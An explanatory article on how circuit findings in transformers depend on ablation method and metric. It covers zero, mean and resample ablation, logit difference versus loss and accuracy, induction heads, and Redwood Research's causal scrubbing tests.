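# Circuit findings that held up under different ablations and metrics: induction heads and modular addition

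## Circuits, ablations and metrics

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase or adding two numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits as they try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow. They mainly test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of the network, running it again and measuring how much the output changes.

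That test doesn't specify how to remove a part or what to measure afterwards, and the combination of these choices can change whether a component looks important. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the scores of well-known circuits shifted with apparently minor changes of method. A few findings, however, have kept their main components when researchers changed the method. The main ones are induction heads and a trigonometric algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Induction heads are components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the model more likely to predict the word that followed it.

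### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. It turns each token into a vector (its embedding), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.

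Circuit researchers mostly describe a transformer's layers in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added, so a component near the end can use what a component near the start added. The components that add to the stream are attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately.

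This additive structure makes ablation a natural experiment to run, because one can subtract a single head's contribution and leave the other terms of the sum in place. But later components take the altered stream as input, so their contributions may also change.

An attention head does two separable jobs. Its output at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, the weights A_ij fix how much position i draws on position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices that fix what gets carried across. Two further matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce the weights by comparing the current position with each earlier one. Elhage and colleagues accordingly separate a head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, from its OV circuit, which determines what it copies and how that affects the output. A previous-token head, for example, puts most of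 its weight on the position just before the current one and copies that token's identity forward, where an induction head can use it. The split also allows a gentler intervention than removing a whole head. In an attention knockout, the experimenter blocks the head from attending to chosen positions and leaves the rest of it intact.

### What a circuit claim asserts

A circuit is a subgraph of a model that is responsible for some behaviour. The graph's nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the routes between them through the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the most studied example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked with GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a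 drink to" with "Mary". The proposed circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

A circuit claim specifies which components matter, for which behaviour, how they connect, and what each one computes. Removing heads directly tests which ones matter for a behaviour, but only loosely tests how they connect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, caution that such experiments establish nothing about behaviour on kinds of prompt that the researchers didn't test. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) still defines a circuit as a graph of heads and MLP blocks, and applies this definition to models that write out long chains of reasoning.

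### Three ways to remove a head

Take a head's output on an input x, and choose a reference set of inputs. The output splits into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over the reference set, and δ(x) is the remainder, which varies with the input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, which removes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different input x′, which keeps μ and swaps δ(x) for δ(x′).

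How a head's output splits into μ and δ depends on both the head and the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated, and did so separately for each sentence template. Their μ kept the template's grammar and the fact that the head was outputting some name, but lost which name it was and the fact that one name had occurred twice. Had they averaged over the original sentences, which always repeat a name, the information that a name was repeated would have survived the ablation.

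To compare the three methods, suppose that the quantity of interest is a linear function of the head's output, w·h. The usual case is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct token minus its score for a chosen wrong token. (The match is slightly inexact, because transformers rescale the residual stream before computing logits.) The fall that each ablation causes is then:

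- zero ablation: w·μ + w·δ(x)
- mean ablation: w·δ(x)
- resample ablation: w·δ(x) − w·δ(x′)

By construction, δ averages to zero over the reference set. Averaging the results over many random draws of x′ from that set therefore removes the last term, and the resampling effect equals the mean-ablation effect. Zero ablation differs from both by w·μ, the contribution of the constant part.

This can matter a lot, as an example with two heads shows. Head A's contribution to the logit difference has no constant part and a part of size 2.0 that varies with the input. Head B's contribution has a constant part of 2.0 and a varying part of only 0.1.

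| | Constant part | Varying part | Fall under zero ablation | Fall under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Zero ablation ranks B slightly ahead of A, while mean ablation ranks A first by a factor of twenty. Neither ranking is a mistake. Suppose the model must choose between "is" and "are", and B pushes towards "is" by about the same amount whatever the sentence. B then contributes a good deal to the final score but hardly helps the model work out whether the subject is singular. Miller and colleagues make the same distinction for indirect objects. They say zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation suits those who take that decision as given.

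Resampling replaces A's output with its output on another input. If the varying part is −2.0 on that input, the logit difference falls by 4.0, twice as much as if the head were removed, because the head has lost its correct signal and now carries a wrong one. If +2.0 and −2.0 are equally common, a random draw lowers the logit difference by either 0 or 4.0, and the average is again 2.0. But instead of drawing at random, experimenters often pair each prompt with a near-copy that has a different answer. If every partner carries the opposite signal, the logit difference falls by 4.0 in every trial. Heimersheim and Nanda favour such pairs for their precision. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" isolates what the model does with the landmark, while a partner prompt in Italian would isolate the language. However, the result describes the difference between the two prompts,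 so a head that gives the same output on both will appear to do nothing.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the actual input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as some other input or puts later components into a state that did not occur in training. Of the 4.0 in the example, 2.0 is deletion and 2.0 is spoofing.

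Replacing a component's output with a constant can also feed misleading information to later layers if they respond to it nonlinearly. Zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, and Wang and colleagues suspected that later components rely on a head's average output as a built-in offset. They found zero ablation noisy in practice. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, add that zero can be so unusual a value that it acts as a strong signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a model down to the parts that one task required, and had to keep more components for the same performance when it used zero ablation. The mean is usually closer to what later layers normally receive, though an average over many names may be a vector that the head never produces.

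Li and Janson estimated how much ablation damage comes from spoofing, meaning the effect of the replacement value itself rather than the loss of information. They searched for the constant replacement that harms the model least, which they call optimal ablation. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP block, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. These results suggest that, on this task at least, most of the damage measured by the three standard methods comes from spoofing. Effect sizes measured with one method are therefore a poor guide to those measured with another.

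### Metrics

The same ablation can appear to have a large or small effect depending on the metric. Logit difference is the most common metric for tasks with one right answer and an obvious wrong one. It suits the architecture because each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logit difference is roughly the sum of the components' contributions. It also cancels out anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a head that boosts all names equally.

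Probability, as a metric, is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and researchers also use it on ordinary text, where there is no designated wrong answer. Accuracy records only whether the model ranked the correct token first. Two other metrics measure in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns or tasks from its prompt. The token-loss difference is how much better the model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones, and few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers on a task that the prompt teaches with a few examples. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the full output distributions of the ablated and intact models, and is zero only when the two are identical.

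Wang and colleagues report three of these quantities for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The logit difference averages 3.56, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability is only 49%. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) calculate in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of roughly 33 to 1 between the two names. The right name's probability can still be near 49% because other tokens account for much of the rest.

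A simplified model with two possible tokens shows how the metrics can give different results. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.

| Logit difference after ablation | Probability of correct token | Loss | KL divergence from intact model | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.02 | yes |
| 4 (no change) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.07 | yes |
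| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.21 | no |

An ablation that reduces the logit difference from 4 to 2 halves the model's margin, but the probability only falls from 0.98 to 0.88 and accuracy doesn't change. If the logit difference falls by another 3, to -1, the probability drops to 0.27 and the answer becomes wrong. When ten heads each contribute a little, accuracy may show no effect from any of them, or may show an effect only for whichever head happens to move the model across the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics when searching for a circuit and consider accuracy better suited to confirming it. They also advise computing several metrics each time, since agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone.

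The top row of the table represents a head that works against the right answer, so removing it raises both logit difference and probability. KL divergence registers a change of 0.02, but it has no sign and so cannot distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one. Probability can also miss such heads. GPT-2 small has two heads that push against the correct name, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for them by running the model on an altered prompt and restoring one head at a time to its original output. On the altered prompt, the probability of the original name was already down to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their cut-off for detection was a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads produced a fall of 0.022, so probability missed it, although logit difference detected it.

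Logit difference can mislead in the opposite direction. On an altered prompt, the wrong answer has a higher logit than the right one, so the logit difference is negative. Any intervention that just damages the model, pushing all its logits towards equality, raises the difference towards zero, which looks like partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals the error.

The difference between ablations also depends on the metric. Suppose head A accounts for 2.0 of an intact logit difference of 4. Mean ablation leaves a logit difference of 2 and, in the two-token model, a loss of 0.13. Resampling leaves a logit difference of 4 or 0 with equal chance. The average logit difference is again 2, but the average loss is 0.36, because falling from 2 to 0 raises the loss much more than rising from 2 to 4 lowers it. Mean ablation and average resampling give equal results only for linear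 metrics. With loss or KL divergence, resampling on average shows at least as much damage as mean ablation, and usually more, as long as the head feeds linearly into the logits.

### Needed, and enough

To test whether a candidate circuit is necessary for a behaviour, an experimenter can remove the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. To test whether it is sufficient, the experimenter can remove everything else, the circuit's complement, and see whether the behaviour survives. The usual score for a circuit, faithfulness, measures sufficiency. It is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the complement is ablated. For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that remained, and obtained 87%.

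A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If an output requires both components A and B, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but supplying only one to a model that lacks both has no effect. If either component is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both look dispensable. The second case occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads that had been nearly inactive took over part of the copying. Such compensation is usually incomplete. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing an important head still showed an effect, but at under a third of its true size.

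Zhang and Nanda searched by restoring components to a model running on an altered prompt, which gives yet another kind of evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Corrupting either part breaks the behaviour, but restoring the neuron's output alone repairs it, because that output already depends on what the head copied. A researcher who relied on restoration would report a circuit of one neuron and miss the head.

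The sufficiency test is also more sensitive to the choice of ablation. Removing a circuit disturbs a few dozen components, while removing everything outside it disturbs nearly the whole model. Under zero ablation, all the components outside the circuit lose the constant part of their output at once.

### What "held up" can mean

When a researcher repeats an ablation study with a different replacement value or metric, the finding may hold up in the sense that the same components rank highest. The standard measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten heads with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. A looser requirement is that each component's effect keeps the same sign, so if removing a head hurt the model before, it still does. A stricter one is that the effects stay similar in size.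 A finding can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, when the ablation changes from zero to mean, heads A and B both keep their sign and A's effect stays exactly the same size, but B loses 95% of its effect and the order of the two heads reverses.

Different ablation methods can produce effects of similar size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, removed each circuit by zero ablation, and then repeated the work with mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. The drops also differed little in size, which the correlation alone does not show.

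The sign of an ablation's effect can differ between benchmarks. When Park and colleagues zeroed a few supposed reasoning heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, its score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 81.9 to 78.3, but its score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, rose from 40.0 to 53.3. The AIME has only thirty problems, so the rise amounts to four more correct answers and may be largely noise.

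In the last sense of "held up", the effect still exceeds that of a matched random control, which ablates the same number of other heads, ideally in the same layers. The control is needed because removing any part of a network tends to do some harm, and removing certain parts does harm on every task. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP block in GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the prompt, so a control that ignored depth could make an ordinary early component look special. Li and Subramani define necessity by this kind of comparison. They subtract the model's accuracy without the circuit from its accuracy without a random set of equal size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, then divide by the accuracy of the intact model. For sufficiency, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test whether a proposed circuit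 reproduces the model better than a set proportion of randomly drawn circuits.

A drop in performance is hard to interpret without a comparison. When Park and colleagues removed a group of heads they had identified on trivia questions from a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, its AIME score fell from 30.0 to zero. Removing the reasoning heads instead lowered the score only to 26.6, a drop that might have looked like confirmation on its own.

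Even clearly beating random heads shows only that a circuit matters, not that it is specific to its task. Li and Subramani found that most of their circuits beat the random control. But with one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did.

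## 2021–2022: induction heads and the first removal experiments

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021 while reverse-engineering transformers with only two attention layers and no MLP blocks. In models this small, they could explain from the weights how the heads work. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for the same heads in larger models, removed them from small ones, and argued that they might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They had much better evidence that the heads exist and complete repeated text than they had for this broader claim, and they graded the strength of their evidence accordingly.

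### How two heads complete a repeat

Both papers use the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions Mrs Dursley several times, as a test text. Suppose the surname is split into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", and a model that has already processed "Mrs Dursley" once has now reached "Mrs Durs". Two heads in different layers produce the continuation "ley" as follows.

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back, to "urs", and adds a copy of that token's identity to the residual stream. The copy occupies different dimensions from the position's own token, so the stream at "ley" now holds both "ley" and the fact that "urs" came before it.
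2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer compares the current token with the preceding-token copies at all earlier positions. The best match is the first "ley", because its copy is "urs".
3. The induction head attends to that position and copies the token that stands there, which raises the logit for "ley".

The previous-token head makes its copies at every position, whatever the tokens are, so the same steps also produce "D" after the second "Mrs". If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head mostly attends to a special marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

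A single attention layer can't do this. A head's attention score depends only on what the residual stream holds at the two positions it compares, and before the first layer runs, the stream at "ley" contains no information about "urs". Elhage and colleagues found a cruder kind of copying in one-layer models, where heads attend to earlier tokens that would plausibly follow the current one and raise their logits. These heads rely on learned statistics about which tokens go together, so they help little when two tokens appear side by side for the first time.

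The mechanism also shows up in the algebra. Before normalisation, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Write e_j for the embedding of the token at position j, and P for the product W_O W_V of the previous-token head. Leaving out the other heads, the stream at position j after the first layer is e_j + P e_(j−1). If the stream at position i is just e_i, the score becomes

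s_ij = e_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_j + e_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P e_(j−1)

The first term compares the current token with the token at j, which doesn't help with induction. The second compares the current token with the token before j. When the second term is large for identical tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output feeds into another head's keys, the vectors that W_K produces.

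### Signs in the weights

Researchers can check two predictions of this account without running the model. The second term of the score defines a matching matrix, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its diagonal entries, where the row and column are the same token, should be large. The head's copying matrix has the same shape and shows how attending to a given token changes every token's logit. Its diagonal should also be strongly positive, since attending to "ley" should raise the logit of "ley".

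With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has around 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each matrix by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the copying matrix is a weighted mix of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means attending to this mix raises the logits of the same mix. The eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the diagonal, so if nearly all of them are positive, tokens on average raise their own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. In the two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices.

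Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their unusually strong K-composition. This did not make the eigenvalue evidence circular, because strong composition could equally have produced negative eigenvalues, and it did not constrain the copying matrix at all. However, the eigenvalues only establish copying on average. A matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

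Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later corrected a software bug in the measurement of which heads feed into which. In the corrected results, the previous-token head remained important, but two of the induction heads also used a second early head, which attends to the last several tokens.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, recovered the two-step mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model with one head per layer. They trained it on lists of items and labels, each ending with an item whose label the model had to supply. The first layer's weights made each position attend to the one before, and the second layer matched the current token against what the first had fetched. In a simplified version of the model, they proved under idealised conditions that training could change only 19 combinations of weights. In practice,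 three of these grew large, one each for fetching the preceding item, matching it and outputting the label. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only those three to change, the induction head formed slightly faster. The three are therefore enough for this task, though the task requires only induction.

### A definition by behaviour

Weights are much harder to analyse once a model has MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

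To measure prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the attention each head paid to the tokens an induction head would attend to. This average is the induction score. For copying, they took the head's direct contribution to the logits and computed the share of the total increase that went to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. In random text, no token is a more plausible successor than any other, which rules out the cruder copying found in one-layer models. Heads fall along a continuum on both scores, with a clear group well above chance.

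This definition makes the later removal experiments easier to interpret. Olsson and colleagues identified the heads from attention and logits on random tokens, then tested their importance by the loss on ordinary text, so a head couldn't qualify just because removing it raised the loss. The definition also doesn't require previous-token heads, so it covers any wiring that produces the same behaviour.

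### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in training. Most were small, with one to six layers, and about half of these had no MLP blocks. Six, which they called full-scale models, had from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. This difference started below 0.15 nats, jumped to about 0.4 within the first few billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, so a difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The jump produced a visible bump in the loss curve, and induction heads appeared over the same period. One-layer models, which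 can't form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

The model's errors changed as induction would predict. After the jump, the model was better at predicting "leys" in a later mention of "The Dursleys". It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text and the model now predicted "D". General improvement would explain the first change but not the second.

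Still, two things can develop together because of a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are one result among many. Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by altering the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from another head. In these "smeared key" models, the key at each position is a blend of its own key and the previous position's:

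k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own α, and σ keeps the blending weight between 0 and 1. With this change, a one-layer model showed the jump, and a two-layer model showed it earlier than an unmodified two-layer model did.

The one-layer result is more informative because a model with one attention layer can't combine heads across layers, so the improvement in that model can't have come from some other kind of composition. But the experiment only shows that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models. Larger models have many more heads, and Olsson and colleagues thought the most serious alternative was that other combinations of heads form at the same time and account for much of the gain. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each full-scale model, compared with 200 for each small one, so the matching timing was weaker evidence for the full-scale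 models.

### Removing heads one at a time

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations. Each set a single head's output to zero in a small model, at one checkpoint, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. Their appendix describes two ways to do this.

A full ablation is ordinary zero ablation, which can change both where later heads attend and what they copy. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the experimenter first runs the intact model and saves every attention pattern, then zeroes the head and reruns the model with the saved patterns forced on all heads. Later heads still attend where they did before, so only the content they copy can change.

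Elhage and colleagues had used the same method of freezing attention patterns to remove whole classes of paths through the two-layer model. They found that chains in which one head copies another head's output contributed little to the model's performance, and concluded that the individual second-layer heads were most worth studying. But freezing the patterns leaves K-composition intact, so the test couldn't measure how much the induction heads depended on the previous-token head.

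The same is true of the single-head ablations. A previous-token head matters mainly because it affects where an induction head attends. A pattern-preserving ablation holds the induction head's attention pattern fixed when the previous-token head is removed, so the previous-token head can look unimportant. A full ablation would remove the information the induction head needs to find a match. The two methods can therefore give very different estimates of the importance of the previous-token head, which is half of the mechanism.

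The results of full and pattern-preserving ablation differ much less for the induction heads themselves. In the attention-only models, these heads form in the last layer, where there are no later attention patterns to freeze, so the two ablations are the same operation. In the five- and six-layer models with MLP blocks, more of the induction heads form in the second-to-last layer, so the choice of ablation could make some difference.

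The head-by-head results in the main comparison of models all come from pattern-preserving ablation. Olsson and colleagues refer readers to the appendix for the full-ablation results.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the difference, which can happen even when the removal makes the model worse. Suppose the loss is 3.4 at token 50 and 3.0 at token 500, and removing a head that handles ordinary grammar raises these to 3.7 and 3.2. The model is worse at both positions, but the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.5 because, late in the text, the model can use the context to make some of the predictions it previously made using grammar.

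Olsson and colleagues also used a second metric, which doesn't compare early and late tokens. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed over the jump, then compared this pattern with the changes each ablation caused. Removing an induction head changed the losses in roughly the opposite direction, as if undoing part of the jump. The induction heads therefore stood out under two summaries of the same ablations, which is some evidence that the finding wasn't an artefact of choosing tokens 50 and 500.

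Olsson and colleagues listed three exceptions as unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that wasn't an induction head also had an effect like reversing the jump. In the six-layer model with MLP blocks, one induction head affected the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from the rest. In the four-layer model with MLP blocks, the effects were far less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models.

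### How far the evidence reached

The ablations are easiest to interpret in attention-only models. When attention patterns are frozen, these models' logits are almost exactly the sum of contributions from each head and from the current token's embedding. The embedding's contribution contains no information about earlier text, so all in-context learning must come from the heads, and removing a head subtracts its contribution.

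This simple accounting fails in models with MLP blocks. Zeroing a head can disrupt neurons through what Li and Janson later called spoofing, and removing heads one at a time understates their importance when an MLP block needs only one of the two. Similar heads can also mask each other's importance in attention-only models, because the normalisation before the logits rescales the remaining output.

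Olsson and colleagues didn't run ablations on the full-scale models. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the parameter count, and each ablation costs more in a bigger model, so a complete set for a model a thousand times larger costs about ten thousand times as much. They summarised their strongest evidence for each claim like this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP blocks | Full-scale |
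|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Even "medium" is a generous rating for the bottom-right entry, which rests on the timing of the jump, measured at few checkpoints, and on an extrapolation from small models. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching words in earlier translations of a sentence. Another was tested on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These examples make it plausible that the heads do more than literal copying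 in large models, but they cover only a few chosen heads and tasks, and Olsson and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing these heads.

The token-loss difference also barely distinguishes small models from large ones. It was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, and it varied little between models when Olsson and colleagues compared other pairs of positions. The larger models had lower loss throughout, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. That advantage is already present by token 50, so it cancels when the later loss is subtracted. The metric therefore probably misses much of what people mean by in-context learning. Whether induction heads explain few-shot accuracy remained a separate question that researchers were still testing in 2025 and 2026.

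### Two outside replications

Olsson and colleagues invited comments from outside researchers and published two replications with the paper. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second.

Besides ablating a head, Redwood's researchers replaced its attention scores with an idealised version written by hand, leaving the rest of the head unchanged. They compared the rise in loss from this replacement with the rise from ablation. If the idealised scores capture everything useful about where the head attends, the loss should hardly rise.

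For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to the start of the text and to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token recovered about 65%. Also allowing matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The standard description of a previous-token head was therefore nearly complete in these models, while about a quarter of the induction head's effect depended on attention outside these patterns. Ablation alone wouldn't have revealed this gap, because it removes the explained and unexplained parts of a head's effect together. Redwood later tested the mechanism more strictly with causal scrubbing, a method that uses resampling.

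The other replication extended the finding to models that Olsson and colleagues hadn't trained. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families, and found candidate heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. In one head of the largest GPT-2 model, nearly every token in a repeated Harry Potter paragraph attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. Lieberum reported attention and effects on logits but no ablations, so this replication is better evidence that the heads exist than that they are important.

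### The same behaviour with different wiring

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second way to build an induction head, which uses positions instead of preceding tokens. Suppose "urs" first occurs at position 5, "ley" follows at position 6, and "urs" occurs again at position 40. At position 40, an early head attends to the earlier "urs" and copies its position, 5, into the residual stream. The induction head turns that position into a query for position 6, attends there, and copies "ley".

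A model can shift the copied position from 5 to 6 if it encodes positions as combinations of sine waves, because moving one place forward is then a rotation that a weight matrix can apply. This is a form of Q-composition, since the earlier head's output feeds into the induction head's query but not its keys. It requires the model to put position information into the residual stream. GPT-2 does this, but the models that Olsson and colleagues trained did not.

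GPT-2 small has the necessary early heads. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT 2* describes three first-layer heads that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. One of them favours nearby copies, and its attention decays exponentially with distance. The illustrated guide *Induction heads* says the position-based version seems to form less easily, because the model has to move positions around and do arithmetic on them, although much depends on the architecture.

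On repeated text, both versions attend to the same token and raise the same logit, so they can get equally high induction scores. Removing the induction head stops the copying in either case. Removing the early heads distinguishes them, because a model that relies on K-composition needs its previous-token head, while one that relies on positions needs the head that finds duplicates. The finding that induction heads matter can therefore hold in two models even when different circuits feed those heads.

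## 2022: testing the induction mechanism by resampling

Removing a whole head can show that it matters, but not whether the textbook account of its inputs is complete. In 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test based on resampling and applied it to the induction heads of a small language model. The heads still mattered under resampling ablation, but the textbook account of their inputs explained only about a third of their effect.

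### How causal scrubbing works

Any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some information doesn't matter. If a previous-token head only copies the identity of the preceding token, for instance, its output on any other text with the same token in that place should serve just as well. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps of this kind that a hypothesis allows, and makes them together:

1. The researchers write the model as a graph of computations. They write the hypothesis as a smaller graph, match its nodes to parts of the model, and state which feature of the input each part carries.
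2. They give each path through the model its own copy of the input, so that a head can receive one text by one route and a different text by another. As long as all the copies are the same, the output doesn't change.
3. They work backwards from the output. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, they draw another text that agrees with the original on the relevant feature. For a part that doesn't matter, any text will do.
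4. They run the model on this mixture and compare its average loss with the original.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the output of a head in a bracket-checking model depends only on whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Researchers may then replace the head's output on "()()" with its output on "(())" or "))((", because the counts are equal in all three. If the output also depends on which bracket comes first, the last swap will raise the loss.

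Ordinary resample ablation is the simplest case, testing the hypothesis that a component carries nothing relevant. As with any resampling, a low score can result from gaps in the hypothesis or from spoofing, where the swapped-in text introduces misleading signals.

Making all the swaps at once produces one score for the whole explanation, and stops redundant routes from covering for each other.

### Loss recovered

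Redwood scored each hypothesis by how much of the model's performance survived the swaps:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_scrubbed) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact model and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_removed is the loss in a baseline condition, which in the induction study was running the induction heads on an unrelated text. A hypothesis scores 100% if the swaps leave the average loss unchanged, and 0% if they raise it to L_removed.

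The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that the researchers have understood 35% of the mechanism. In the induction study, L_original was 0.160 and L_removed was 0.213. If a set of swaps brought the loss down to 0.155, the score would be 109%. This could happen if the swaps disabled something that was hurting the model's predictions, such as a tendency to copy the wrong word. A scrubbed loss of 0.220 would give a score of −13%. An induction head with partly wrong inputs may cause the model to assign high probability to the wrong token, which can be worse than getting no useful signal from the head.

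### The heads and their textbook inputs

Redwood studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The model adds position information to queries and keys but never to the residual stream, which rules out the position-based induction that Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of in GPT-2. From the attention patterns, the researchers picked out two induction heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, and a previous-token head in the first layer, 0.0. Layers and heads are counted from zero, so 1.5 means head 5 in layer 1.

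The researchers measured loss only on predictions made right after tokens where induction tends to help. They chose these tokens by comparing two simple predictors. One used how often each token follows another, and the second also counted what had followed the token earlier in the same text. The researchers didn't exclude cases where induction gave the wrong answer, so the model still had to use induction selectively to achieve a low loss.

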